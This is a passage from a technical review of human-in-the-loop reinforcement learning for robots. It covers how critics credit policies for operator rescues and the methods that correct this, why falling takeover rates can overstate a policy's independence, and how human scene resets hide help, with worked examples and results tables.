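A critic learns from these labels to predict the chance of success, p. A second estimate predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. The policy then imitates its own successful actions, each with the weight

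1 + tanh((1 − p)A + pB)

where A measures how much the action raised the chance of success and B how much faster than expected it brought the robot towards the goal. When success is uncertain, the weight depends mainly on A. When success is likely, it depends mainly on B, so training favors speed.

If the operator frees a jammed pod and finishes the task, the reckless action gets neither credit nor blame. The policy doesn't copy it as a success, but the critic learns that jamming is bad only from attempts in which the pod stays jammed. Fang and colleagues' data include such attempts, because their operator stepped in on only about half of the failing ones. The operator's success still has some influence, because the estimate of remaining steps also learns from successful takeovers.

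The team tested HABC on a two-armed robot with three tasks involving soft objects. Each training round added 100 attempts, and each test had 50 trials.

| Task | Supervised starting policy | HABC after three rounds | Best HABC version after more rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Fill a snack bag and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

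The last column overstates the gain somewhat, because choosing the best of several tested versions partly selects for luck. On the snack bag, successes rose from 6 to 11 after three rounds, which could be chance.

The experiments don't show how much the credit rule contributed. A version of HABC without the estimate of remaining steps still beat the comparison methods, including one that lacked the credit rule. But that method also used a different critic and a different rule for choosing what to imitate. It discarded roughly three quarters of the policy's own frames, whereas HABC drops frames from failures and gives varying weights to those from successes. Fang and colleagues don't report training HABC with the outcome assigned to every action in the attempt, which would isolate the credit rule's effect.

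An operator can reduce the false credit without any new rule by handing control back early. Suppose the operator only frees the pod and returns it to the starting position, which works 95 percent of the time. The policy then takes the careful approach, which is worth 0.60. Under an ordinary critic, jamming the pod is worth 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57, slightly less than the 0.60 for taking the careful approach from the start.

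### Lowering the value of the mistake

PACT, the version of HIL-SERL in which Liu and colleagues assign lower value to mistakes, works on the critic's estimates directly. A separate network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how far the task has progressed. Where its estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks the policy's actions as a mistake. It then compares two of the critic's values at the moment of the takeover, one for the policy's action and one for the operator's:

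D = max(Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, operator's action), 0)

D is positive only if the critic wrongly gives the higher value to the policy's action. PACT subtracts a share of D from the critic's target for every action in the marked stretch. The share rises from about 5 percent at the start of the stretch to 100 percent at the end.

With no discounting, the corrected target for the last action before a takeover is the lower of the two values in the formula. If the critic rates the operator's action on the jammed pod at 0.95 and the policy's at 0.99, the value of the reckless approach falls from 0.99 to 0.95. If the critic rates the policy's action at 0.80, D is zero and the reckless approach keeps its value of 0.80, which is still higher than 0.60. A mistake that lasts several steps can lose more value because the subtractions add up. But PACT mainly corrects a critic that rates the policy's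 action above the operator's, and part of the credit for the rescue can remain.

PACT trains the policy directly towards the operator's actions, which addresses the problem by changing the policy's behaviour. If the policy learns to free the pod itself, it should be credited with some of the value.

PACT's advantage over HIL-SERL across five tasks reflects both changes combined. The team also tested the method with each change removed in turn, on one task that involved inserting a block into a matching slot. After 30 minutes of training, the full method succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the critic correction and 80 percent without direct policy training. This is the most specific evidence from a physical robot that correcting the critic helps, though it comes from a single task.

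Liu and colleagues also compared the critics' estimates with the discounted reward that followed in rescued attempts. On the marked mistakes, HIL-SERL's estimates were too high by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the task, while PACT's were too low by 0.04 to 0.15. But that reward includes the operator's success, so even a critic with no error by this measure would still credit the policy for being rescued. PACT's low estimates may therefore be closer to what the policy could achieve alone.

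### Keeping a bonus out of earlier steps

Q-OIL rewards corrections instead of penalizing takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus b to every step when the operator is in control, to encourage the policy to explore what the operator does. With a single critic, this would increase the credit the policy gets for being rescued. A bonus of 0.1 over a ten-step takeover could add a full point to the value of the jammed position, and the Bellman update would pass that value back to the reckless approach that led there.

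Q-OIL therefore trains two critics, with these targets:

- Task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic. Both targets take the value of the next step from the task critic, which never receives the bonus, so the bonus raises the value only of the action that earns it, not of the actions that led to it. The bonus therefore makes freeing the pod more attractive without making it more attractive to jam the pod in the first place.

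Q-OIL prevents the leak that its own bonus would cause, but the ordinary reward for success still passes backward through the task critic, so the reckless approach can keep its original value of 0.95.

In simulation, the team varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. Success with two critics was stable across this range, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. In a navigation example on a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic spread the bonus over all the visited squares, and the policy got stuck.

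The bonus seems useful. With it, Q-OIL got a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials. A similar method without the bonus never succeeded, even though the operator took over 36 times during its training, compared with 17 times during Q-OIL's.

### A simulation in which the leak made no difference

The most direct fix is to treat a takeover as the end of the attempt. The critic's value estimate then excludes everything that happens afterward, which is equivalent to setting q to zero. The reckless approach is valued at 0 and the careful one at 0.60, whether or not the operator rescues the robot when it fails.

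Ankile and colleagues tried giving no credit for rescues on the simulated Square task, in which a robot places a nut on a peg. Their critic normally passes value backward through takeovers. When they treated the frames under the operator's control as final, the success rate was 92.0 percent, compared with 91.6 percent for the normal critic. These are averages over five training runs, with standard errors of 1.7 and 0.75 points. The results are consistent with a true effect of three points in either direction, but not with a large one.

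This is surprising at first, because their critic should be especially prone to the leak. It estimates the value of a position from the better actions recorded there, and for a jammed pod those would be the operator's. But the critic has much less influence on the policy than in HIL-SERL, where the policy learns to do whatever the critic rates highly. Here the policy learns only by imitating people, and the critic picks one of the actions the policy proposes. Even if the critic overrates the reckless approach, it can't choose it unless the policy proposes it. The error also can't build up from round to round, because the policy doesn't imitate the critic's choices.

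Ranking is not completely safe, though. If 2 percent of the policy's proposals are reckless, the chance that at least one of 32 is reckless is 1 − 0.98³², or 48 percent. With the 128 proposals used in this experiment, the chance is 92 percent, so a critic that overrates reckless proposals would select one nearly every time.

That evidently didn't happen on the Square task, perhaps because the critic had little influence. In later simulated experiments on the same task, using the critic to choose among 32 proposals raised success by only 0.4 points over using a single proposal. The critics in those experiments also had the penalty for takeover frames. If the normal critic in the earlier comparison had it too, the penalty would already have offset some of the false credit. The team didn't test the repair on the physical robots, where the critic's choices did raise success.

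### Robots that learn to do nothing

Penalties for takeovers can lead a policy to avoid the task. Suppose the robot can also wait in front of the coffee machine for a reward of zero. If the operator rescues every failure, the careful approach is worth 0.98 − 0.40c, where c is the penalty per takeover, so waiting becomes the better choice once c exceeds 2.45. The threshold is much lower early in training. A beginner that succeeds 10 percent of the time is worth 0.955 − 0.90c, so waiting is better at any penalty above about 1.06. A penalty of 1.5 would suit the careful approach but would stop the beginner from practicing. Something similar may have happened to the simulated car that stayed parked when Li, Peng and Zhou gave every takeover the same penalty.

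Waiting is attractive only if it doesn't lead to a takeover, so operators who step in when progress stalls would penalize it. But under some safety rules, operators don't step in for a stall. In the robotic-hand experiments by Yin and colleagues, the operator stepped in only to prevent drops and workspace violations, so an idle hand would never have caused a takeover. Under such a rule, a robot trained with a method like RLIF, which has no task reward, could learn to do nothing, but Yin and colleagues keep a reward for completing the task.

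### Blame for needless takeovers

Penalizing a policy for a takeover also assumes that the policy was at fault. Suppose a fast approach succeeds 90 percent of the time without help but looks alarming, so the operator takes over a random half of the attempts and completes 95 percent of those. A slow approach succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the operator never takes over.

| Training signal | Fast approach | Slow approach |
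| --- | --- | --- |
| True value with nobody there | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary critic | 0.925 | 0.70 |
| Takeover cost of 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| Takeovers as the only reward (RLIF) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Takeover ends the attempt | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| No outcome for actions before a takeover (HABC) | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The ordinary critic chooses correctly here, while three of the repairs teach the robot to be slow because the operator is nervous.

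Yin and colleagues try to limit this effect by keeping the operator's habits out of the critic. Their system, WHIRL, learns to predict the probability of a takeover at the next step and penalizes the policy for actions that make one likely. The penalty never enters the Bellman update, so it doesn't lower the value of earlier steps, but it still discourages the action just before a needless takeover. In tests without takeovers, the policy picked up an object and placed it correctly in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 for a similar method without the predictions. WHIRL also predicts rewards, the robot's next state and the end of the attempt, so the takeover penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

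HABC's rule estimates the fast approach's success rate correctly because the operator interrupted attempts at random. It makes the opposite error, overestimating success, when the operator interrupts only attempts that are really failing. Suppose that, without help, 60 of 100 careful attempts at the coffee machine would succeed and 40 would fail. If the operator rescues half of the failing attempts, the rule leaves those 20 out. The critic then learns from 60 successes and 20 failures, and estimates a success rate of 75 percent instead of 60.

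This error is easy to correct if the operator decides at random which failing attempts to leave alone, for example by following a coin toss on a screen. Counting each of the 20 remaining failures twice, to stand in for the ones that were rescued, then brings the estimate back to 60 percent. The operator has to let 20 attempts fail that could have been rescued, so the method suits tasks in which a failure does no damage.

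## Experiments on when an operator's help starts and stops

Ankile and colleagues varied when the operator was present during HIL-SERL training in simulation, whereas experiments that change only the training signal keep the operator there throughout. Their runs come close to the matched-training test because they used the same learning algorithm and starting demonstrations, and the team compared them at equal numbers of robot steps.

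In the narrow version of Square, the nut-and-peg task, the peg stays in one place and the nut starts at any angle within a strip of 0.5 by 11.5 centimeters. The policy starts with no skill, but training uses 100 recorded demonstrations from the first step. Every 10,000 steps, the team ran the policy without an operator's help in 50 attempts from fixed starting positions.

### An operator from the first step

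Three training sessions had an operator from the beginning, but the operator helped differently in each. In one, the operator took over in most attempts. In another, the operator let the policy fail 25 times and then took over in occasional short bursts. In the third, the operator took over for long stretches. In these last two sessions, the operator also ended hopeless attempts early.

| Session | Robot steps | Human share of steps | Success in training, with help | Successes in untouched attempts | Success alone at the end |
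| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent takeovers | 130,000 | 47.5% | 37% | 0 of 112 | 0% |
| Short bursts | 130,000 | 22.9% | 13% | 0 of 363 | 0% |
| Long takeovers | 90,000 | 51.3% | 24% | 0 of 162 | 0% |
| No operator | 130,000 | 0% | – | – | 26% |

After 12.0 hours of operator time, the policies had completed none of the 637 training attempts in which nobody took over. The run without an operator was succeeding in about a quarter of its tests by 130,000 steps. Under the matched-training test, that difference counts as rescue dependence.

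The cause may simply be lack of practice, since the policy isn't practicing while the operator drives. Without an operator, this algorithm typically needs about 80,000 steps before its first successes. The policy had control for only about 68,000 steps in the session with frequent takeovers and 44,000 in the one with long takeovers. It had about 100,000 in the session with short bursts, so it should have only just started to succeed.

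False credit for rescues could also have contributed. All of the roughly 420 successful attempts in these sessions included a takeover, so apart from the demonstrations, the critic was trained only on successes that involved a rescue. Luo and colleagues, who developed HIL-SERL, warn against frequent long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because they inflate the critic's estimates and can make training unstable. But Ankile and colleagues don't report what the critics learned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false credit from that of lost practice.

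A software fault makes these results harder to interpret. The gripper's open-or-close setting carried over from one takeover to the next, so the operator's first action could flip the gripper by mistake. This happened at 128 of 228 takeovers in the session with short bursts. The fault affected all of the session with frequent takeovers and about the first 62,000 steps of the session with short bursts.

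Ankile and colleagues argue that the fault doesn't explain the failures, because the session with long takeovers ran entirely on corrected software and also ended with a score of zero. That session is limited evidence, because it stopped at 90,000 steps, when a policy trained without an operator would barely have begun to succeed. The session with short bursts is better evidence. When the team fixed the fault, the affected takeovers made up only 0.7 percent of the half of the training data that holds demonstrations and corrections, and the policy still scored zero in its final test, 68,000 steps later. Its best test score in the session was 8 percent.

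The team also checked whether ending hopeless attempts early slows learning. In five runs without an operator it made no clear difference, though the margin of error was 12 percentage points. A more basic limitation is that each session with an operator is a single training run, as is the one without.

### Sending the operator away

From 130,000 steps on, the team included short bursts without an operator, and the policy then learned the task. It first reached 30 percent success at 200,000 steps and finished at 78 percent after 300,000. The run that never had an operator first reached 30 percent at 150,000 steps and finished at 90 percent.

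Most of the 50,000-step delay disappears if we count only the steps in which the policy had control. The operator had used about 30,000 of the first 130,000 steps, so the policy reached 30 percent after about 170,000 steps of its own, only 20,000 more than the run without an operator. The final scores are consistent with this. The policy succeeded 78 percent of the time after about 270,000 steps of its own, while the run without an operator first reached 80 percent at 250,000. Each test had 50 attempts, so neither comparison is precise, and the policy trained with an operator had scored as high as 86 percent before its final test.

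So the early help mainly made training take longer, and didn't leave the policy permanently unable to work alone. False credit in the first phase is still possible, because the critic would have had plenty of chances to correct its estimates during the 170,000 steps without rescue.

### Bringing the operator in later

The team also tried the reverse order. They copied the run without an operator at 150,000 steps, when the policy succeeded in 36 percent of tests, and added an operator to the copy. The copy first reached 80 percent at 210,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for the original run, and ended at 94 percent, compared with 90. The faster learning is more interesting than the final difference, which is two successes out of 50, or about one standard error. The help took 3.1 hours of operator time, and the operator took over in 35 percent of attempts and for 15.6 percent of steps.

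HIL-SERL's 94 percent in the earlier comparison with RLPD came from this run. The finding that takeovers did no net harm on the narrow task therefore applies only when the operator starts helping after the policy has begun to succeed.

The same kind of help can slow a beginner and speed up a policy that already succeeds a third of the time. One plausible reason is that the better policy produces its own successes and failures for the critic to compare, and the operator fills in the cases that still go wrong. Imitation learning doesn't need the policy's own successes, and it can make good use of takeovers even when the policy starts out much worse. On the breakfast-bowl task of Ai and colleagues, four rounds of corrections raised the policy's success rate from 1 of 25 attempts to 24 of 25.

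### A 93-point gap without dependence

In the broad version of Square, the nut can start anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 centimeters and the peg anywhere in an area of 40 by 40 centimeters. Without an operator, the best result of HIL-SERL's policy in a million steps was one success in 50 attempts. Since there were no first successes to wait for, Ankile and colleagues added an operator at 200,000 steps, when the policy lifted the nut in 13 of 50 tests but never finished the task.

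From 440,000 steps on, the operator took over in 85 to 96 percent of attempts, and the assisted success rate rose to 95 percent. At 500,000 steps, the policy succeeded alone in 2 percent of tests, so the success rate in training overstated how well the robot had learned the task.

But this 93-point gap isn't evidence of rescue dependence, because the policy that trained alone couldn't do the task either. The operator seems to have helped a little. Across 30 tests between 210,000 and 500,000 steps, the policy trained with an operator averaged 2.0 percent success and the one trained without averaged 0.1 percent. The first scored higher in 19 tests and tied in the other 11. That was a tiny benefit for 7.9 hours of work, and assisted success rose because the operator was doing more of the task.

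### The results on physical robots

Luo and colleagues also had an operator from the beginning, and their policies worked very well without one. They tested 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. The policy succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, so a true success rate below 97 percent is unlikely. The timing belt needed the most training, at 6 hours.

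The team also trained policies without takeovers, giving them 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to make up for the missing corrections. These policies inserted the memory card in 48 percent of trials and never completed the dashboard task, whereas the policies trained with takeovers succeeded every time on both. Training with rescue available therefore made the policy far better at working alone on these two tasks. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, both versions reached 100 percent, but this result has little bearing on takeovers because the team considered them impractical for such a fast movement.

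The team also interfered with some of the trained policies during tasks. When they forced the gripper open, the policy grasped again, and when they moved the circuit board while the robot was inserting the card, the policy followed the slot. Luo and colleagues give these as examples and don't report success rates, but the examples show that a policy trained with an operator at hand can still recover on its own when something goes wrong.

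Yin and colleagues made another comparison on physical hardware, using a robotic hand. Two of their methods improved the same imitation policy through reinforcement learning, one without takeovers and one with them. Across five tasks, the policies trained without takeovers succeeded alone in 95 of 130 trials and those trained with them in 93 of 130. The two never differed by more than one trial on any task. With one training run per method and task, a difference of about 10 percentage points in either direction is still possible, but there is no sign of a large effect.

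### How much the starting positions vary

The physical tasks of Luo and colleagues started from a much smaller range of positions than the broad nut task.

| Task | What varies at the start | Time limit | HIL-SERL alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory card (physical) | Arm, by 4 cm and 6° | 10 s | 100% |
| Furniture side panel (physical) | Arm, by 8 cm and 1° | 10 s | 100% |
| Cable into clip (physical) | Cable, by 4 cm and 10° | 12 s | 100% |
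| Nut onto peg, narrow (simulated) | Nut, within 0.5 × 11.5 cm at any angle | 20 s | 94%, with an operator from step 150,000 |
| Nut onto peg, broad (simulated) | Nut, within 23 × 51 cm at any angle; peg, within 40 × 40 cm | 20 s | 2% |

These ranges aren't fully comparable. In the first two rows, only the arm's starting position varied, and the policy represented movements relative to that position, which removes much of the variation. The robot also began both of those tasks with the part already in its gripper, whereas in the nut task it has to find a good grasp at any angle before it can place the nut.

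The physical tasks were also quicker to learn. Training on the memory card took about 32,000 steps in total, less than half of what the simulated nut task needed for its first success. Help from the beginning does less damage if the policy soon succeeds by itself. Luo and colleagues also put every correction into the buffer that holds the demonstrations, while Ankile and colleagues added only corrections from successful attempts. Any of these differences could explain why early help worked in one setting and not in the other.

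Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the starting conditions extensively. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* tested HIL-SERL on physical tasks where objects could move by up to 30 centimeters along each axis. Over 15 trials per task, HIL-SERL's policies closed a trash bin in 93 percent of trials, picked up a spoon in 47 percent, pushed a T-shaped block into place in 27 percent, and never hung a decorative knot on a hook. Training lasted 40 to 65 minutes, so more time might have helped.

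HG-DAgger policies trained with takeovers for the same length of time did at least as well as HIL-SERL on all four tasks, reaching 87 percent with the spoon and 53 percent with the knot. The operator's presence therefore can't be the whole reason for HIL-SERL's failures. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning needs more time to explore a larger space.

### Why fewer takeovers don't prove independence

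Developers often present a falling takeover rate as a sign that a policy needs less help. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the human share of time steps fell to zero, and the trials without help confirmed that the policies were ready. But the takeover rate depends on the operator as well as the policy:

H = (1 − p)c + pf

The policy in the worked example succeeded alone half the time (p = 0.5), and its watchful operator took over in 59 percent of attempts. If the operator relaxed and caught only half of the coming failures (c = 0.5) while interrupting 5 percent of the would-be successes (f = 0.05), the takeover rate would drop to 27.5 percent without any change in the policy.

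Ai and colleagues had three people with different amounts of experience each supervise a robot hanging a mug for three rounds of 25 attempts. The cumulative share of time steps under human control fell from 16.1 to 11.8 percent for the first operator, from 34.6 to 19.9 percent for the second, and from 16.4 to 14.7 percent for the third. If all three started with the same policy, as the design suggests, the second operator was initially in control more than twice as much as the others for reasons unrelated to the policy.

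The later decline is harder to interpret. Each operator's corrections trained a separate policy, so the policies may have improved by different amounts, and the operators may have become quicker at correcting. Both of the study's measures, the human share and the number of attempts without a takeover, come from attempts with an operator standing by. In the team's main study of eight tasks, the time under human control per attempt fell by 72 percent while the autonomous success rate rose above 90 percent, so a drop in human control can accompany real progress.

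Yin and colleagues' experiments show how misleading the curves can be. The table compares WHIRL with a similar method without its takeover predictions. The human share is an average over five attempts, taken towards the end of training.

| Task | Human share, without predictions | Alone, without predictions | Human share, WHIRL | Alone, WHIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a cube | 0% | 25/30 | 0% | 30/30 |
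| Pick up a LEGO piece | 0% | 23/30 | 0% | 29/30 |
| Pick up and place | 0% | 18/30 | 0% | 27/30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 11.3% | 15/20 | 1.8% | 19/20 |

Both methods reached zero takeovers on the first three tasks, but their scores differed by 17 to 30 points when nobody could help. The method without predictions also did better alone on the drawer than at picking up and placing, even though the operator still controlled 11.3 percent of the steps on the drawer and had stopped taking over in the other task.

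The operator's instructions probably explain part of this, since they didn't require a takeover when an attempt merely ran out of time. Chance may also contribute. A policy that needs help in 20 percent of attempts will get through five in a row without any 33 percent of the time, and a long training run has many chances for such a streak. Over 20 attempts, the number Luo and colleagues averaged over, the probability falls to about 1 percent. The tested policies also weren't always the latest ones, because Yin and colleagues chose the version closest to a fixed training budget and some of the curves continue beyond it.

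A takeover curve is more useful alongside the success rate from the same attempts. If robot and operator together succeed in a share A of attempts, and the operator takes over in a share H, the policy completed at least A − H by itself. With 98 percent success and takeovers in 10 percent of attempts, the policy succeeds alone at least 88 percent of the time, provided the starting conditions stay the same and the sample is large enough. A takeover rate of zero doesn't establish a minimum like this if nobody counts the attempts that ran out of time.

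### Fading out help

Luo and colleagues plan for the operator to step in often at first, to show ways of completing the task from various states, and less often as the policy improves. In their experience, the policy learns faster if the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. Takeovers therefore decline partly because the operator is following this plan, which is another reason to test the policy alone.

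*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* warns that stepping in at every minor mistake makes the policy "overly reliant on human assistance". The warning comes from the team's practical experience, not from a controlled experiment comparing frequent with infrequent takeovers. In the paper's written procedure, the operator completes the first three to five attempts in full. After that, the operator mostly lets a robot that has gone badly off course keep exploring. If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier on the next attempt, at the point where the trouble begins.

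The influence of an operator's past help can fade more slowly than the help itself. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that Q-OIL's bonus for corrections fades on its own, because training samples evenly from all stored steps and corrections become a smaller share of them. But if the operator controlled a fifth of the first 200,000 steps and then stopped, corrections would still make up a tenth of the stored steps after another 200,000.

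Neither published schedule has been tested directly against constant help or a late start. The simulated nut task results suggest waiting until the policy has had some success by itself, while the memory card and dashboard results favor helping from the beginning. For a policy that learns from scratch, an easy precaution is to train a copy without an operator for a while and see whether it begins to succeed before an operator spends hours on takeovers.

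## Human resets as a hidden form of help

An operator who never touches the controls may still help the robot after every attempt. When the robot drops a part, someone puts it back in its starting place so the robot can try again. Neither the takeover rate nor the human share of time steps includes this work, because it happens between attempts. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in its experiments with physical robot arms. Nobody intervened during an attempt and a program chose the starting positions, but people placed the objects by hand.

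Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that a reset can replenish supplies, undo changes to the surroundings or rescue the robot from a bad position. If the robot knocks a cup off the table, a reset keeps it from losing every later attempt that needs the cup. The reset also returns the robot to the states it has practiced most, so small errors don't build up from one task to the next.

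The autonomous success rate still includes the effect of human resets, since each attempt starts from a prepared scene. The matched-training test doesn't detect this effect, because both policies get the same help with resets.

### A shift of 20 tasks

Suppose a robot has to fit 20 parts in a shift and succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts. If someone clears the workspace after every failure, it fits 18 parts on average. Now suppose nobody is there, and a dropped part blocks every later task. The chance of an unbroken run is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The robot finishes task number k only if it succeeds at that task and all the ones before it, so the expected number of tasks finished before the first failure is

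0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰ ≈ 7.9

The same policy therefore completes 90 percent of the work in one case and 40 percent in the other. With occasional visits, the figure falls in between.

| When someone clears the workspace | Visits during the shift | Tasks finished on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After every task | 19 | 18.0 |
| After every 5 tasks | 3 | 14.7 |
| After every 10 tasks | 1 | 11.7 |
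| Never | 0 | 7.9 |

Most real failures are less drastic. If only one failure in ten blocks the later tasks, the robot finishes 16.4 of 20 tasks without resets, close to the 18 it finishes with them. Over 200 tasks, however, it finishes about 78 without resets and 180 with them. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives the general rule. If the risk of getting stuck for good at step t is εₜ, the chance that the robot is not yet stuck is the product of (1 − εₜ) over all steps so far. As long as the risk stays above some fixed positive level, however small, this product shrinks towards zero.

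### Training with rare resets

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, made the frequency of resets part of the mathematical description of the learning problem. After the robot takes action a in state s, the next state comes from

(1 − ε) p(· | s, a) + ε ρ(·)

Here p describes what normally happens, ρ is the distribution of starting states, and ε is the chance of a reset at each step. On average, a reset comes every 1/ε steps. Most experiments use one every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of robot time. If someone stopped by every few hours or days to do it, resets would come every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

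They define two ways to evaluate a robot that learns like this. Deployed evaluation tests the best policy the algorithm has found so far from a starting state, without adding the test data to the training data. Continuing evaluation averages the reward the robot collects over all of training, including time spent exploring or getting back into position. For a cleaning robot, the deployed score measures how well it cleans a messy home after training, and the continuing score measures how clean the home stays while it learns.

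The continuing and deployed scores can rank methods differently. In one simulated task from the EARL benchmark, a gripper moves a mug to marked goals on a table and earns reward whenever the mug is at the current goal. Of four methods trained with rare resets, a standard algorithm had the highest continuing score, but its final policy had the lowest deployed score. A robot can earn reward at every step by leaving the mug at its goal, but doing so doesn't teach it how to move the mug there.

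Sharma and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a critic together, with resets every 1,000 to 200,000 steps. As resets became rarer, performance fell sharply on two simulated tasks. When a cheetah had to learn to run, the critic became unstable because its estimate at each step builds on its estimate at the next, and this chain of estimates grew with the time between resets. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps largely solved the problem. The same change didn't help when a fish had to learn to swim to a target. Unlike the cheetah, which can keep running forever, the fish has to leave the target before it can practice reaching it again.

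In the benchmark, rare resets came every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, and frequent resets came roughly a thousand times as often. The table shows deployed scores, out of a maximum of 1, on three of the six tasks. The last column gives the best result among three methods designed to need few resets.

| Simulated task | Standard algorithm, frequent resets | Standard algorithm, rare resets | Best specialized method, rare resets |
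| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a mug to marked places | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Close a door | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Insert a peg | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

### Stuck at the goal, or stuck away from it

Zhu, Yu and colleagues had already examined why actor-critic learning stalls without resets in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They simulated a three-fingered hand that had to move and turn a loose object into a target position. Given exact positions and a hand-written reward, soft actor-critic needed about 200,000 samples to reach the required accuracy during training with resets, and 500,000 without them. Given camera images instead, it needed 800,000 samples with resets and never reached that accuracy without them.

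Even the policy that did well in training without resets did very poorly when tested from other starting positions. The likely explanation goes like this:

1. At some point the object reaches the target.
2. The reward is highest there, so the policy learns to keep it there.
3. Nothing moves the object away, so nearly all new data come from around the target.
4. The critic and the policy learn little about the rest of the workspace, where the tests begin.

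A person who resets the scene also chooses what the robot practices. Zhu, Yu and colleagues write that a reset "encodes some prior information about the task", because it shows the robot which states it will have to succeed from. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses resets this way in simulation, starting some attempts with the robot reaching for an object, some with the object firmly in its grip and some with it almost in place. The paper reports that reinforcement learning fails on long tasks if training covers only a narrow range of situations.

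A robot can also get stuck far from its goal. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested four common algorithms on five simulated tasks without resets. In all five, the robot can always get back to where it was, so permanent damage can't explain any failure. In one run, a humanoid that was supposed to stand up stayed in nearly the same poor posture for long periods. Random resets, on average one every 1,000 steps, moved it out of such postures.

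A simulated swimmer failed for a different reason. One of the angles in its input drifted to about −50 radians, so the network kept receiving values it had not been given before. Converting each angle to its equivalent within a single turn improved soft actor-critic's result by about 1,000 percent without any resets. Much of the resets' benefit on this task had therefore come from compensating for a badly chosen input. On a pushing task, all four algorithms learned reasonably well without resets, and adding random ones changed the results by 2 percent or less.

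Resetting only the robot's body can also help it learn. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach targets, each of which stayed in place until the arm reached it. When the arm no longer returned to its starting pose every 50 steps, it failed to learn or learned much more slowly in most of the ten training runs. It often stopped moving or stayed pressed against a joint's limit. A robot can usually return its own arm to a starting pose without a person's help, but it can't usually put back an object that is on the floor.

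### When objects leave the robot's reach

These problems also affect large models that have already learned from many demonstrations. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, on 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each task lasted 80 steps and began where the last one ended, unless there was a reset. The tests started from freshly arranged scenes.

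| Scene reset during training | OpenVLA, success in tests | SpatialVLA, success in tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After every task | 65% | 65% |
| After every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| After every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

When resets were rare during training, success peaked just after each reset and then declined as the objects spread out and eventually left the robot's reach. The robot could then earn no reward, so it had nothing to learn from until the next reset. Returning the gripper to its usual pose between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 points with a reset every 4 tasks and by 10 points with one every 32.

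The team then added a reset whenever an object had fallen off the table or moved out of reach. Together with returning the gripper to its usual pose, this raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14 to 64 percent, so most of the remaining harm came from scenes the robot could no longer fix. Resetting only those scenes also worked better than resetting on a schedule when each method was allowed 1,000 resets. But the check relied on exact object positions from the simulator. With a physical robot, someone or something has to notice that an object is missing and fetch it.

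Shaik and Venkataraman isolated the effect of irreversible mistakes in a simulation where a robot arm moved objects around a table. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs in which an object became permanently unreachable rose from 10 to 95 percent for policies trained without resets. It stayed at zero for policies trained with resets, but part of that difference follows from the setup, since a reset brings a fallen object back. In a better control, they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects fell off the table as often as before, but none was permanently lost.

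Better control can't always replace the person who picks things up. In a related test, a cube was already sliding towards the edge and the arm couldn't get in front of it. In the hardest version, the arm lost about 95 percent of the cubes, even when its controller had exact information about which states were still recoverable.

### Policies that have only practiced in tidy scenes

Frequent resets make learning easier, but they can leave a policy less able to cope with an untidy workspace. Sharma and colleagues tested the final policies for the mug task from positions spread evenly over the table. Performance fell by 37.4 percent for the policy trained with frequent resets, compared with 14.3 and 2 percent for two policies trained with rare resets. These two came from specialized methods, so the difference isn't due to the resets alone.

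Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison, similar to a matched-training test but with resets as the help. They trained each model for 2.9 million steps, once with a reset after every task and once with a reset after every four tasks. Then they had the policies perform four tasks in a row in scenes where objects started close together or overlapping. All the policies did about equally well on the first task. On the second task of sequences seen in training, OpenVLA succeeded 26 percent of the time after training with frequent resets and 40 percent after training with rarer ones. SpatialVLA succeeded 18 and 33 percent of the time, respectively. By the fourth task, rarer resets had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and nearly tripled SpatialVLA's. The advantage also held for sequences the policies hadn't seen.

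This is direct evidence that training with frequent resets can make a policy perform worse in a continuing run, and a test limited to single tasks would have missed most of this effect. Fewer resets are not always better, though, because policies trained with a reset every 32 tasks learned almost nothing unless they had further help. The test lasted four tasks, the same as the interval between resets when the better policies were trained, so it can't show how they would do over a longer shift.

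### The work behind autonomous data collection

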